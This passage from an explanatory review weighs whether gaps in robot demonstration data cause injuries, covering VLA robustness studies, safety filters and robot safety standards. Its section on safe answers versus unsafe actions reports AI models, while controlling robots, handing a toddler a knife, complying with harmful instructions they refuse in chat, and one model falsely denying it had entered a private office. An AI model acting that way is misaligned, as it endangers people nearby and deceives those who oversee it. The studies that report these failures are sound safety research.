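Success from a new starting pose ranges from 6.6% to 96.2% across policies, although their task demonstrations have much the same gap. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that differences in robustness come from design, specifically how the vision-language model's output reaches the part of the policy that produces actions. The paper's own policy lost only 1.6 points when the lighting changed, but it succeeded in just 9.8% of tasks when the camera was moved.

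These policies also differ in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of design. But *ΔWAM* reports its results without the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its competitors had, so extra robot data is unlikely to explain its 96.2%. A coverage gap makes a failure possible, and the model's design strongly influences whether it happens. No design in the table closes every gap. *ΔWAM* handles new starting poses best and rearranged objects worst.

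Fei and colleagues attribute some of the robustness they found to varied training data, citing π0 as an example. Their results only partly support this, since π0 was the second worst of the ten policies they tested at handling a new starting pose.

### An injury in public

Evidence from robots in ordinary use could show whether these failures hurt anyone, but the best-known recent case is a poor example of a coverage gap. In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, Lim (2026) reported in June, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, that a humanoid robot had kicked a kindergarten boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China. The robot was performing martial arts when the boy leaned in close and a spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, the model that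 operators controlled for HIW500.

Missing data may not have caused this incident, although it resembles the harm a gap could cause, since small children rarely appear in robot demonstration data and this child came closer than anyone expected. Lim describes shows of this kind as programmed routines. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports the parents' complaint that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

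Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot was using a policy that had learned from demonstrations how to behave around people. If the kick was part of a fixed routine, it would have happened no matter who was standing there, and demonstrations with children would not have prevented it. A barrier or an automatic stop might have prevented the injury. The same is probably true of an incident in March when, according to Lim, a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi and injured another child.

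### What it would take to blame the data

To attribute an injury to a coverage gap, investigators would have to confirm from the robot's logs that a learned policy was controlling its movements at the time. They would also need the training data, to check whether it contained similar situations and what the demonstrators did in them. Companies rarely publish enough for an outsider to do this.

If a robot arm injures someone, finding a gap in its demonstration data does not show that the gap caused the injury. Investigators could test this by reconstructing the scene with a dummy in the person's place and running the original policy several times. They could then retrain the policy with demonstrations that fill the gap, keep everything else the same, and repeat the runs. If the arm usually hits the dummy under the original policy but usually stops under the retrained one, the missing data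 was very probably a cause. If it hits the dummy under both, the arm may have been too fast or the cameras badly placed.

Injury counts can reveal a pattern only when compared with how often each group encounters the robots. Suppose a company's robots have 50,000 close encounters with adults and 2,000 with children, and make unintended contact 10 times with adults and 4 times with children. The contact rate is 0.02% for adults and 0.2% for children, so a child is ten times as likely to be hit in any one encounter. The overall rate is 0.027%, only slightly above the adult rate, so publishing that figure alone would make the robots seem uniformly safe.

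The company would need to act on the higher rate for children whatever its cause. But the rate wouldn't prove that a gap in the data was responsible, because children also move suddenly and come closer to things that interest them. To find out, the company would have to retrain the policy with more demonstrations involving children and see whether the rate fell more for children than for adults.

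### What remains unmeasured

The largest public datasets probably contain a few people, but nobody seems to have measured how much a few reduce collisions. In Song and colleagues' main comparison, the share of episodes with a person is either zero or 100%. A more informative experiment would keep the total at 200 episodes and include a person in 0, 2, 10, 50 or 200 of them. If collisions fell steeply between 2 and 10, developers could fix much of the problem by adding a few such episodes. If they fell only between 50 and 200, adding a few episodes with wheelchair users to a large dataset would do very little to prevent collisions.

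The effect of leaving particular kinds of people out of the training data is also unknown for robot arms. The detector studies found higher miss rates for children, and the HABIT tests found that giving way transfers between adults of different builds, but neither involved a robot arm working near a child. Researchers could test this safely by training one policy on encounters with adult-sized mannequins and another on encounters with both adult-sized and child-sized ones, then moving a child-sized mannequin into each arm's path. Similar comparisons could cover crouching, reaching from behind and lying on the floor.

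The evidence also doesn't connect collisions to injuries. Song and colleagues count any contact with the person or with something they are holding, so brushing a sleeve and striking a wrist count the same. HARP-Bench detects contact from the geometry of a simulated body. Without measurements of force and speed, a drop in collisions can't be used to estimate a drop in injuries. Training with people might mostly eliminate slow, light touches, which would greatly reduce the collision rate but leave dangerous blows as frequent as before.

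## Whether pretraining and scale make up for missing demonstrations

The VLAs in these experiments learned from pretraining images as well as robot demonstrations, and those images presumably include many of children, wheelchairs and people lying on the floor. Someone could therefore accept that robot data leaves these people out and still reject the second premise, because the policy has already learned about them in pretraining. A waiter who has never met a wheelchair user doesn't need 200 supervised attempts before carrying a tray past one. If large models generalise in a similar way, developers should invest in broader pretraining, and the gaps in the demonstrations will matter less each year.

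π0.5 had extensive pretraining and still benefited from HABIT's demonstrations with people, so pretraining had not made them unnecessary for that model. It may still supply part of what a robot needs. When a child reaches over the edge of a table, the policy has to pick the child out of the camera images. It also has to treat the child differently from a jug, for instance by keeping farther away in case the child grabs at the plate. Then it has to move the arm before the plate gets there. Images from the web can help with recognising the child, and text can help with judging what care is due. Neither contains the motor commands for pulling a plate back in half a second.

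### What image and text data add

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) measured how much co-training, or training on the robot's own demonstrations together with other kinds of data, helps a robot policy. The team, mostly from Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 VLAs on different mixtures and tested them in 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones. The baseline learned only from 523 hours of the robot's own demonstrations.

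All the main policies, including the baseline, started from the same pretrained vision-language model. Training on more images and text still substantially improved success under changed lighting, textures and camera settings, on new tasks, and with objects that the robot data didn't contain, which suggests that the original pretraining wasn't enough. The added data made no significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. Lin and colleagues also found that training only on robot data erodes what the vision-language model had learned about images and language, while effective co-training preserves it. A policy can therefore start from a model trained on images of millions of children and lose some of the benefit before it controls a robot arm in a home.

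This is good evidence that easily collected data can help a robot recognise objects missing from its demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it can help a robot respond to people missing from them. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar brush on request has to recognise the brush, but it has already practised the movement on other objects. Backing away from a child is a different movement, which that practice doesn't cover. The robot may also fail to recognise the child, since detectors trained on large image collections have missed children more often than adults.

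Broad training makes new movements easier to learn. Lin and colleagues gave several policies 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing a bag and loading clean dishes into a rack. The policy with the broadest training completed 90.2% of the work on average. The others failed mainly because they were imprecise, for example when screwing a cap onto a bottle. Since even the best policy received the 200 demonstrations, this result doesn't show that broad training can replace them.

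Lin and colleagues found that written descriptions of what people were doing in videos improved robots' performance on new tasks and unfamiliar objects. "Latent actions", which are codes that a network infers from the changes between video frames, helped only when robot data was scarce. The study did not test detailed hand tracking.

### Learning from human video

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues posted *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* in December 2025 and presented a longer version at RSS 2026. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing household tasks, and software reconstructed the positions of their palms and fingers. The researchers converted these positions into the format used for gripper movements, then trained π0.5 further on an even mix of human video and robot demonstrations of the most similar task. Each of the four scenarios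 included something new that appeared in the human video but not in the robot demonstrations.

| Task | New in the human video | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Objects such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

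The first two scores are success rates, the third reflects how many objects the robot placed correctly, and the last is sorting accuracy. The human video for all four tasks totaled only 14 hours. The RSS version adds a harder task, sorting tools into a toolbox and latching the lids. Human video raised the progress score on that task by 59 percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the four comparisons with models that had less pretraining. One had no robot pretraining at all. Others had seen 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, and the last had also seen data from many other kinds of robot. Human video didn't help at 0% or 25%. On the dresser task it didn't help at 50% either, and may have done some harm. It clearly helped at 75% and above, and helped most when pretraining included other robots. Kareer and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining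 leads a model to represent human and robot movements in similar ways. Plots of the model's internal activations fit this explanation, but they don't prove that this similarity causes the improvement.

The egg task best shows what pretraining can do by itself. As pretraining broadened, the policy trained with human video kept improving at sorting, but the policy without it stopped improving because nothing in its data indicated that the eggs should be sorted. Diverse pretraining made it easier to learn sorting from the video but did not replace the video. Slowing down for someone who can't step aside may be similar, since the robot must learn a rule about what to do as well as recognize an unfamiliar sight.

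On the two tidying tasks, π0.5 first writes a short next step and then produces the movement. Kareer and colleagues tested the effect of training each part on human video. When only the part that writes the next step learned from the video, the movement part misapplied the instructions. For example, when told to pick up a spice bottle, it sometimes reached for one already on the tray. When only the movement part learned from the video, the written steps went wrong instead, repeating "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so. The policy did best when both parts had learned from the video.

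These findings suggest that human video could be a safer way to fill some coverage gaps. For example, a parent wearing a camera could clear a table while a toddler reaches across it, without anyone having to stand next to a moving robot. However, none of the scenarios tested whether a robot learned to avoid people. Human video was also a poor substitute on the table-clearing task, where it scored 25% when used alone, compared with 65% for demonstrations on the target robot. In addition, a parent's forearm can brush against a toddler harmlessly, whereas a metal arm moving at the same speed should stop before it gets that close.

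### More data of the same kind

The diversity study by Shi and colleagues also supports breadth over close relevance. A sample drawn from every task beat two narrower ones, although only 59.2% of its episodes used the skills in the test, compared with 71.1% in the sample chosen for relevance. Variety of scenes helped policies cope with unfamiliar conditions more than variety of skills did.

The same study found that pretraining on data from one type of robot can transfer to others as well as pretraining on Open X-Embodiment does, even when Open X-Embodiment includes the robot being tested. This is consistent with Kareer and Lin, whose policies gained from other robots' data, because such data can be useful without being necessary. Shi and colleagues don't claim that pretraining on one robot is always better, and their single-robot data was unusually consistent.

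They report that performance follows a power law as data grows, provided the tasks stay varied. A power law for failures has the form

$$e(N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

where *N* is the amount of data, *e* is the failure rate, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is about 0.15, each doubling of the data removes 10% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about 96 times as much data. (These numbers are an illustration, not the study's estimates.)

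Collecting more data in the same way is an inefficient way to cover people who rarely appear in it. If 100 of a dataset's 100,000 episodes include a wheelchair user, developers would need ten million episodes in total to reach 10,000 that do. Deliberately recording the missing 9,900 would take about a thousandth of the effort, assuming every episode takes the same amount of work. If the collection rules exclude wheelchair users, collecting more data under those rules won't add any episodes that include them.

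Some methods for using data more efficiently could even remove cautious behaviour. Shi and colleagues treat differences in speed between demonstrations as noise, and correcting for them improved performance by 15%, the same gain as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. This makes sense in their tasks, where speeds differ because some operators are quicker than others. But slowing down is often the right response near a person. Developers who use this method on demonstrations recorded around people would need to check that the policy still slows down when it should.

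### General models as robot controllers

The best evidence for the objection comes from models not built for robotics. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a simulated two-armed robot without any robot-specific fine-tuning. The model used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and conventional software worked out the joint movements. Across 2,100 trials of the 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, Astra succeeded more often than any of 40 publicly listed robot policies. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in under 1% of trials with the same set-up. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the robot policies.

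| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Astra also received a written description of each task and how it would be scored. But that extra information can't easily explain a lead of almost 29 points on open-ended instructions. The lead shows that a robot can do many things that no robot demonstration taught it.

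Astra's failures would matter near people. It missed an object moving along a conveyor belt, and it knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for a block. A bystander's hand can also move, and the arm must avoid hitting it. The set-up gave Astra new images only after the arm had finished a movement. At 0.5 m/s, a 40 cm movement takes 0.8 seconds, and Astra couldn't adjust it for a hand that entered the path during that time. The model's computing time would further delay any response.

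Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Astra seemed to them more reliable at interpreting tasks than at carrying them out safely.

Astra does much better when a task depends on memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026), it controlled a simulated arm through 800 episodes of such tasks and succeeded in 92.1%. This was slightly above the reported human score of 90.5%, although the people used a different interface. Most of Astra's 63 failures involved stopping too early or pressing a button at the wrong time. Pairing Astra with a policy trained for the benchmark lowered the success rate to 79.1%.

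Other studies also find that general models are better at planning than at fast physical control. *VICTR* (2026) tested Astra on real robot arms and concluded that physical execution is the bottleneck and that robot-trained policies still performed better. Anthropic reports that its Claude models got better at operating robot dogs through general scaling, without a concerted effort on robotics. But Claude still struggled to nudge a beach ball back to base, which requires noticing quickly when the ball goes off course.

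*Harness VLA* (2026) separates the two abilities more clearly. A general model makes the plan, and a VLA with fixed parameters carries out parts of it. When Astra replaced GPT-5.5 as the planner, success on unfamiliar multi-step tasks rose from 13.8% to 42.5%, but it fell from 92.2% to 87.8% on simple familiar tasks and from 61.3% to 43.8% on familiar multi-step tasks. With only 250 episodes per planner, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the large gain came on tasks where the difficulty was planning something new.

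### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Stronger planning would make robots safer if models acted on the judgements they express in text. Those judgements seem to have improved. In the tests by Azeem and colleagues, models from 2024 or earlier approved taking away people's mobility aids, which users describe as akin to breaking their leg (Lindahl, 2025). *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios and found that they nearly always answered well in text.

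The same models did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things. The researchers found that the models often fail to understand their environment when controlling the robot.

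A gap in a demonstration dataset is a poor explanation for why the robot delivered the knife. Claude is a general model, not a policy cloned from recordings that lacked toddlers. It also gave safe answers about the same situation in text, so it had the relevant knowledge. A model with no robot demonstrations arguably has the largest coverage gap of all, and that may be part of the reason Claude misread the scene. But the robot did deliver the knife, so the fault was not clumsy movement, and recordings of careful arm movements would not stop a model from making a false statement about where it had been.

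*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) rules out missing demonstrations more directly, because its benchmark involves no learned movement. The simulated arm uses ready-made skills such as picking and pouring, and conventional software plans the movements. Each of the eleven tasks pairs an innocent request with a danger in the scene, and the model receives the information that reveals the danger whether it is answering a question or controlling the arm. Across six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Models put the knife there in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer or plan, and in 69 of 120 when they worked step by step.

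The increase occurred only in the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's two models acted unsafely in at most 10% of episodes in every setting. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11% to 31%, with no upward trend. These results are less worrying than those of Anthropic's own study, but that study used scenarios built to surface failures and included a smaller model. SayDo also always includes the clue to the danger in the model's input, which makes scenes somewhat easier to understand.

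In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) found a related problem in sixteen models, which could judge a risk correctly and still fail to find a workable way to handle it.

Models also carry out openly harmful instructions that they would refuse in chat. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), two models that had refused 76% and 100% of written requests refused none of their 201 trials on a real robot. The study traces such failures to uncertain or mistaken perception, faulty reasoning, or poor alignment, in which the model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra completed 60 of 100 harmful trials on the same benchmark and refused two. Yet Astra was among the safest models in SayDo, so a good result on one test of judgement doesn't guarantee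 the same on another.

More data might still help with these failures, but it would have to show decisions, such as what to do when the only free surface is a toy box, or when to stop and ask. *EmbodiSafety* offers 40,000 training examples of roughly this kind. Ordinary teleoperation data contains few such examples because the operator has already decided what to do before the recording starts.

### Which gaps scale will close first

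Scale will probably close gaps in appearance first. Unfamiliar clothes, rooms and mobility aids mostly require a policy to recognise something and then use a movement it has already learned, and broad image data and varied scenes help with that. Gaps in judgement should close next, since newer models plan much better and the best already avoid most of SayDo's hazards, though their performance is still uneven. Quick, precise movement near people is likely to take longest, because Astra is weakest at precision and better planning doesn't make a slow controller faster.

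An experiment could test this by using the Kareer study's levels of pretraining and adding demonstrations that include wheelchair users. At each level, researchers would train one policy with these demonstrations and another with an equal number that include no wheelchair users, then move a dummy in a wheelchair into each arm's path. Suppose that after narrow pretraining, the arms hit the dummy in 40 of 100 trials without the wheelchair demonstrations and 35 with them. If broad pretraining reduced these figures to 4 and 3, scale would have made up for the missing demonstrations. Reductions to 30 and 5 would instead mean that scale had made the demonstrations more valuable, much as it did for human video of egg sorting.

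The researchers could also show the model the images from each collision and ask what is in the arm's path and what the arm should do. If the model identifies the wheelchair user and answers that the arm should stop, its recognition and judgement were probably adequate, and the policy still needs to learn how to stop in time.

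## What safety filters and physical limits catch

A policy that never learned to stop for a hand could still be safe if something else stopped the arm. The third premise is that other protections don't catch all the errors that missing data causes. Some, such as force limits, work for anyone who touches the robot. Others, including many safety filters that override dangerous commands, rely on the same kind of learned vision as the policy and may fail for the same people.

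### Limits on force, speed and distance

The simplest protection is to limit how hard the robot can hit. A moving arm's energy is half its effective mass times the square of its speed, so an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg carries 0.5 joules at 0.5 m/s and 2 joules at 1 m/s. Engineers can also use power and force limiting, which caps the motors' output and stops the arm when its joints meet unexpected resistance. This works the same way for a child, a wheelchair or a cupboard door because the robot doesn't need to recognise what it has hit.

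Someone still has to choose the limits, and the right choice depends on who the robot might hit. A blow that bruises a factory worker could break a frail person's wrist. ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robot installations, excludes healthcare and any site open to the public (ISO, 2025). An arm that meets the standard in a factory may therefore hit too hard for a care home.

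Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. As InMotion's *Cobot Safety* describes it, the robot adjusts its speed to the measured distance from a person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum. The minimum has to allow for how far both of them can move before the arm is at rest. In simplified form, it is

$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_b$$

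where *v<sub>p</sub>* and *v<sub>r</sub>* are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t<sub>r</sub>* is the reaction time and *t<sub>b</sub>* is the braking time. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.2. The minimum is then 0.48 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.58 m. At half the speed and half the braking time, it is still 0.36 m, before any allowance for sensor error.

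These distances are practical in a warehouse aisle but not at a dinner table, where someone is almost always within 58 cm of the plates. An arm that followed the rule would be stopped for most of the meal. For close work, engineers have to accept some risk of contact and limit the force of that contact, or use a filter that lets the arm keep moving in safe directions.

### How a control barrier function filter works

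A common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula for how far the robot is from danger. Here *h* stands for this safety margin, which is a distance, and not for severity of harm as it did earlier. If the gripper must stay at least 10 cm from a hand, *h* is the gap between them minus 10 cm. It is positive when the gripper is safe, zero at the limit and negative when the gripper is too close.

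The filter then limits how fast the margin may shrink. Writing *ḣ* for the rate at which *h* changes, the condition is

$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses (the general version allows a curve instead of a single number). The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the robot starts out safe and always meets the condition, *h* never becomes negative.

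Suppose *α* is 2 per second and the policy commands the gripper to move towards a still hand at 0.5 m/s.

| Gap to the hand | Margin *h* | Fastest approach allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | Nothing |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | Nothing |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | Slows the approach to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | Stops the approach |

In the last step, the filter finds the smallest change to the policy's command that meets the condition. If *a* is the policy's command, the filter chooses

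$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde{a}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde{a} - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(\tilde{a}) + \alpha h \ge 0$$

Suppose the gripper is 20 cm from the hand, and the command would move it towards the hand at 0.5 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s. The filter cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm can slide past. A computer can do this calculation fast enough to check every command, so the filter can respond much sooner than a policy like π0.7. The cameras and the software that locates the hand still add some delay.

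The guarantee depends on the robot tracking the hand's position and motion and being able to carry out the corrected command. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s when they are 20 cm apart, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 m/s to meet the condition. A filter that assumes the hand is still would let the arm advance at 0.2 m/s, so the gap would close at 0.7 m/s.

### What a filter did on a real robot

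Huang and colleagues tested such a filter in their November 2026 work on InteR-VLA, which combines the filter with more varied demonstrations. They used a real Franka arm and two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path.

Each version of the policy was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one kind. In the "normal" set, obstacles were present but never in the way, so the operator always took the direct path. The "diverse" set had no obstacles, but the operator took curved paths or passed to the left or right. In the "avoidance" set, an obstacle blocked the path and the operator went over it or around either side. The table shows the share of 20 rollouts in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

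| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, with filter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Diverse, with filter | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Avoidance, with filter | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Without the filter, the policies trained on normal demonstrations collided in every rollout, even though they had seen the same types of obstacle in training. With the filter, no policy collided. But the filter pushed the arm off the path it had learned, and π0.5 in particular could rarely finish from there. Its rate of closing the drawer fell from 45% of rollouts without the filter to 5% with it. Failing the task is better than hitting the obstacle when the obstacle is someone's hand, but a robot that keeps getting stuck is not much use, and its owner may be tempted to loosen the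 filter or switch it off.

Varied demonstrations largely solved this problem, even when they didn't closely match the test. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 normal demonstrations of the drawer task. The model then closed the drawer safely in 65% of rollouts, compared with 5% after training on normal demonstrations alone. Adding 50 demonstrations instead of 150 still gave safe success rates of 50% with diverse paths and 60% with avoidance. Success on the sponge task also rose as operators showed more ways around the obstacle, with the total number of demonstrations held fixed.

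The filter also prevented every collision when the team changed the obstacles' size, type or location. After training on varied demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of rollouts even with two obstacles in the way or with an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object, whereas after normal training it almost never succeeded.

Better data did not make the filter unnecessary. Huang and colleagues also ran π0.5 on the sponge task without the filter after training it on the varied demonstrations.

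| Demonstrations | Collisions, familiar obstacles | Collisions, unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse, no filter | 20% | 50% |
| Avoidance, no filter | 35% | 65% |

Surprisingly, the policy collided more often when trained on demonstrations of avoiding obstacles than when trained on demonstrations without obstacles. The operators may have passed so close to the obstacles that a small error in copying their motions led to contact. With about 20 rollouts per figure, the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, these results count against the idea that recording the right response is enough to make a policy safe.

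None of the 240 filtered rollouts in the first table had a collision. That is strong evidence that the filter works here, but it is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, a household arm that passed someone 100 times a day would hit them about once a day. The obstacles were also stationary objects. The filter's formula calculates the change in *h* from the robot's movement alone, so the results don't show how well it would handle a moving hand.

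### Looking more than one step ahead

A filter that checks one command at a time reacts only when danger is near. By then the arm may need a long detour, or it may be stuck with no safe command that makes progress. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the barrier condition to the whole action chunk instead. For consecutive positions in the chunk, it becomes

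$$h_{j} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1}$$

With *γ* = 0.1, for example, a 20 cm margin may shrink by at most 2 cm in one step. π0.5, like π0.7, refines each chunk in several passes, and the method corrects the chunk during these passes. The model can then adapt the rest of the movement to the correction, which it can't do when a filter changes the finished command.

On a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes with a filter that looks ahead, compared with 77.9% with an earlier filter that checked single actions. Looking ahead improved task success more, from 68.1% to 81.6%.

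Collisions still occurred in 17.2% of episodes. The method took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain them. One possible reason is that the method represents only the gripper, as an ellipsoid, and treats each obstacle as a sphere. It doesn't check whether the forearm or elbow will hit something. Huang and colleagues' filter has the same limitation because it also represents the robot by the end of its arm. At a table, a robot's elbow may be closer than its gripper to the person in the next chair.

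### When the filter depends on learned vision

A filter needs the positions of obstacles to calculate *h*. Huang and colleagues' filter uses GroundingDINO, a neural network that finds objects in images, and a depth camera that measures how far away they are. If the network misses a child's hand, the filter calculates the margin without it and lets the dangerous command through. The filter's mathematical guarantee still holds for every obstacle the network found. Even when the network detects the child, the hand may be outside the ellipsoid, for instance if the ellipsoid fits the body but not an outstretched arm.

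Detectors miss some groups of people and body positions more than others, so a filter built on one can have its own coverage gaps. These gaps matter most where they overlap with the policy's gaps. Suppose the policy ignores a hand once in 100 approaches, and the filter's detector also misses one hand in 100. If the two failures are independent, they happen together once in 10,000 approaches. But a hand half hidden by a saucepan is hard for both networks to recognize. If the detector misses half of the hands that the policy ignores, both fail once in 200 approaches, which is 50 times as often.

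Some sensors work without recognising what they detect. A light curtain stops the robot when anything breaks its beams, a pressure mat responds to weight, and a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. These devices also have blind spots, but those come from where engineers put them. A scanner at shin height detects legs and wheelchair footrests but not a hand reaching across a table, and its beam may pass over the arm of someone lying on the floor. Touch-sensitive covers and joint sensors have fewer such gaps, but they respond only after contact.

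Engineers could also have the filter treat every surface in the depth image as an obstacle. This would protect people whom the detector doesn't recognise, but the arm would also avoid the plate it is supposed to pick up. The robot has to distinguish what it may touch from what it may not, which usually requires learned vision again. A compromise is to let the arm approach only the object it is handling and keep away from everything else, including anything it can't identify.

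### A humanoid that stops or sits down

Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, relies heavily on detecting people. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) reports that it can move out of a person's way, stop, or sit down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as someone comes around a corner. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers.

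The robot sits because stopping is harder for a machine that has to balance. If an ordinary arm loses power, its brakes can hold it still, but a humanoid falls over. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 m releases about 410 joules, roughly 800 times the energy of the 4 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s. Not all of the energy from the fall would go into a person underneath. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version that had an external safety controller and fell if communication failed. The company then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a controlled stop that finishes before the power cuts out.

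In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an Agility representative says the robot must first recognise that it is facing a human, "not a stone pillar", and then act. The detector's training data therefore affects safety. The representative does not say how often the robot fails to detect people, or whether it misses them more often when they are crouching or using a wheelchair.

A safety rating for a robot's electronics doesn't show whether its detector will recognize a person. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* says the safety computer on an earlier Digit meets performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rating concerns faults such as a broken circuit, so a detector could run perfectly on such a computer and still miss a child. Agility is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for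 AI in safety functions, and says developers should measure how well the models perform, identify why they fail and keep monitoring them after deployment.

### Harms that distance rules miss

Suppose a robot hands someone a hot frying pan. The gripper is holding the handle, so the robot offers the person the hot edge. The pan moves at 0.05 m/s, and a touch would exert very little force, so the speed and force limits don't stop the robot. A distance rule strict enough to prevent the burn would also prevent the robot from handing anyone a cup.

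Engineers could write a second rule that keeps hot surfaces away from skin. The robot would need a thermal camera or some other way to detect that the pan is hot, and someone would have to think of pans in advance. Demonstrations may be more useful here. An operator who sets the pan down with its handle towards the person shows a response that also makes sense for a kettle or a baking tray.

Other harms come from the robot's decisions. A robot that puts a knife in a toy box, as some models did in *SayDo*, or tidies away a cane may stay well clear of everyone while doing it. Stopping can also cause harm if the gripper has closed on someone's fingers and stays closed. If an older person is leaning on the arm for balance, a filter that backs the arm away to restore its 10 cm margin could make them fall.

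The third premise therefore holds, but some gaps matter less than they seem to. Filters can prevent most collisions with obstacles that they locate correctly, and force limits make many of the remaining collisions less serious. Missing demonstrations matter most where a filter's vision has the same gap as the policy's, and where the danger depends little on distance, speed or force.

### What the standards require

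The protections a robot must have depend partly on where it works. ISO has three main standards or drafts that apply to robots near people. The table shows their status in June 2026.

| Standard | Applies to | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installations | Homes, healthcare, public places, and hazards from a robot moving around | Published in 2025 |
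| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition in force; final draft of its replacement awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance, including humanoids | Homes and other non-industrial settings | Committee draft under consultation |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions lists the types of collaboration it now includes: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The new edition also creates a class of very weak robots with less demanding control requirements. ISO's published contents list includes temperature and fire risks, and the shape of grippers.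 But both the standard and the ISO draft for balancing robots exclude inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, a category that arguably includes a pan of hot oil.

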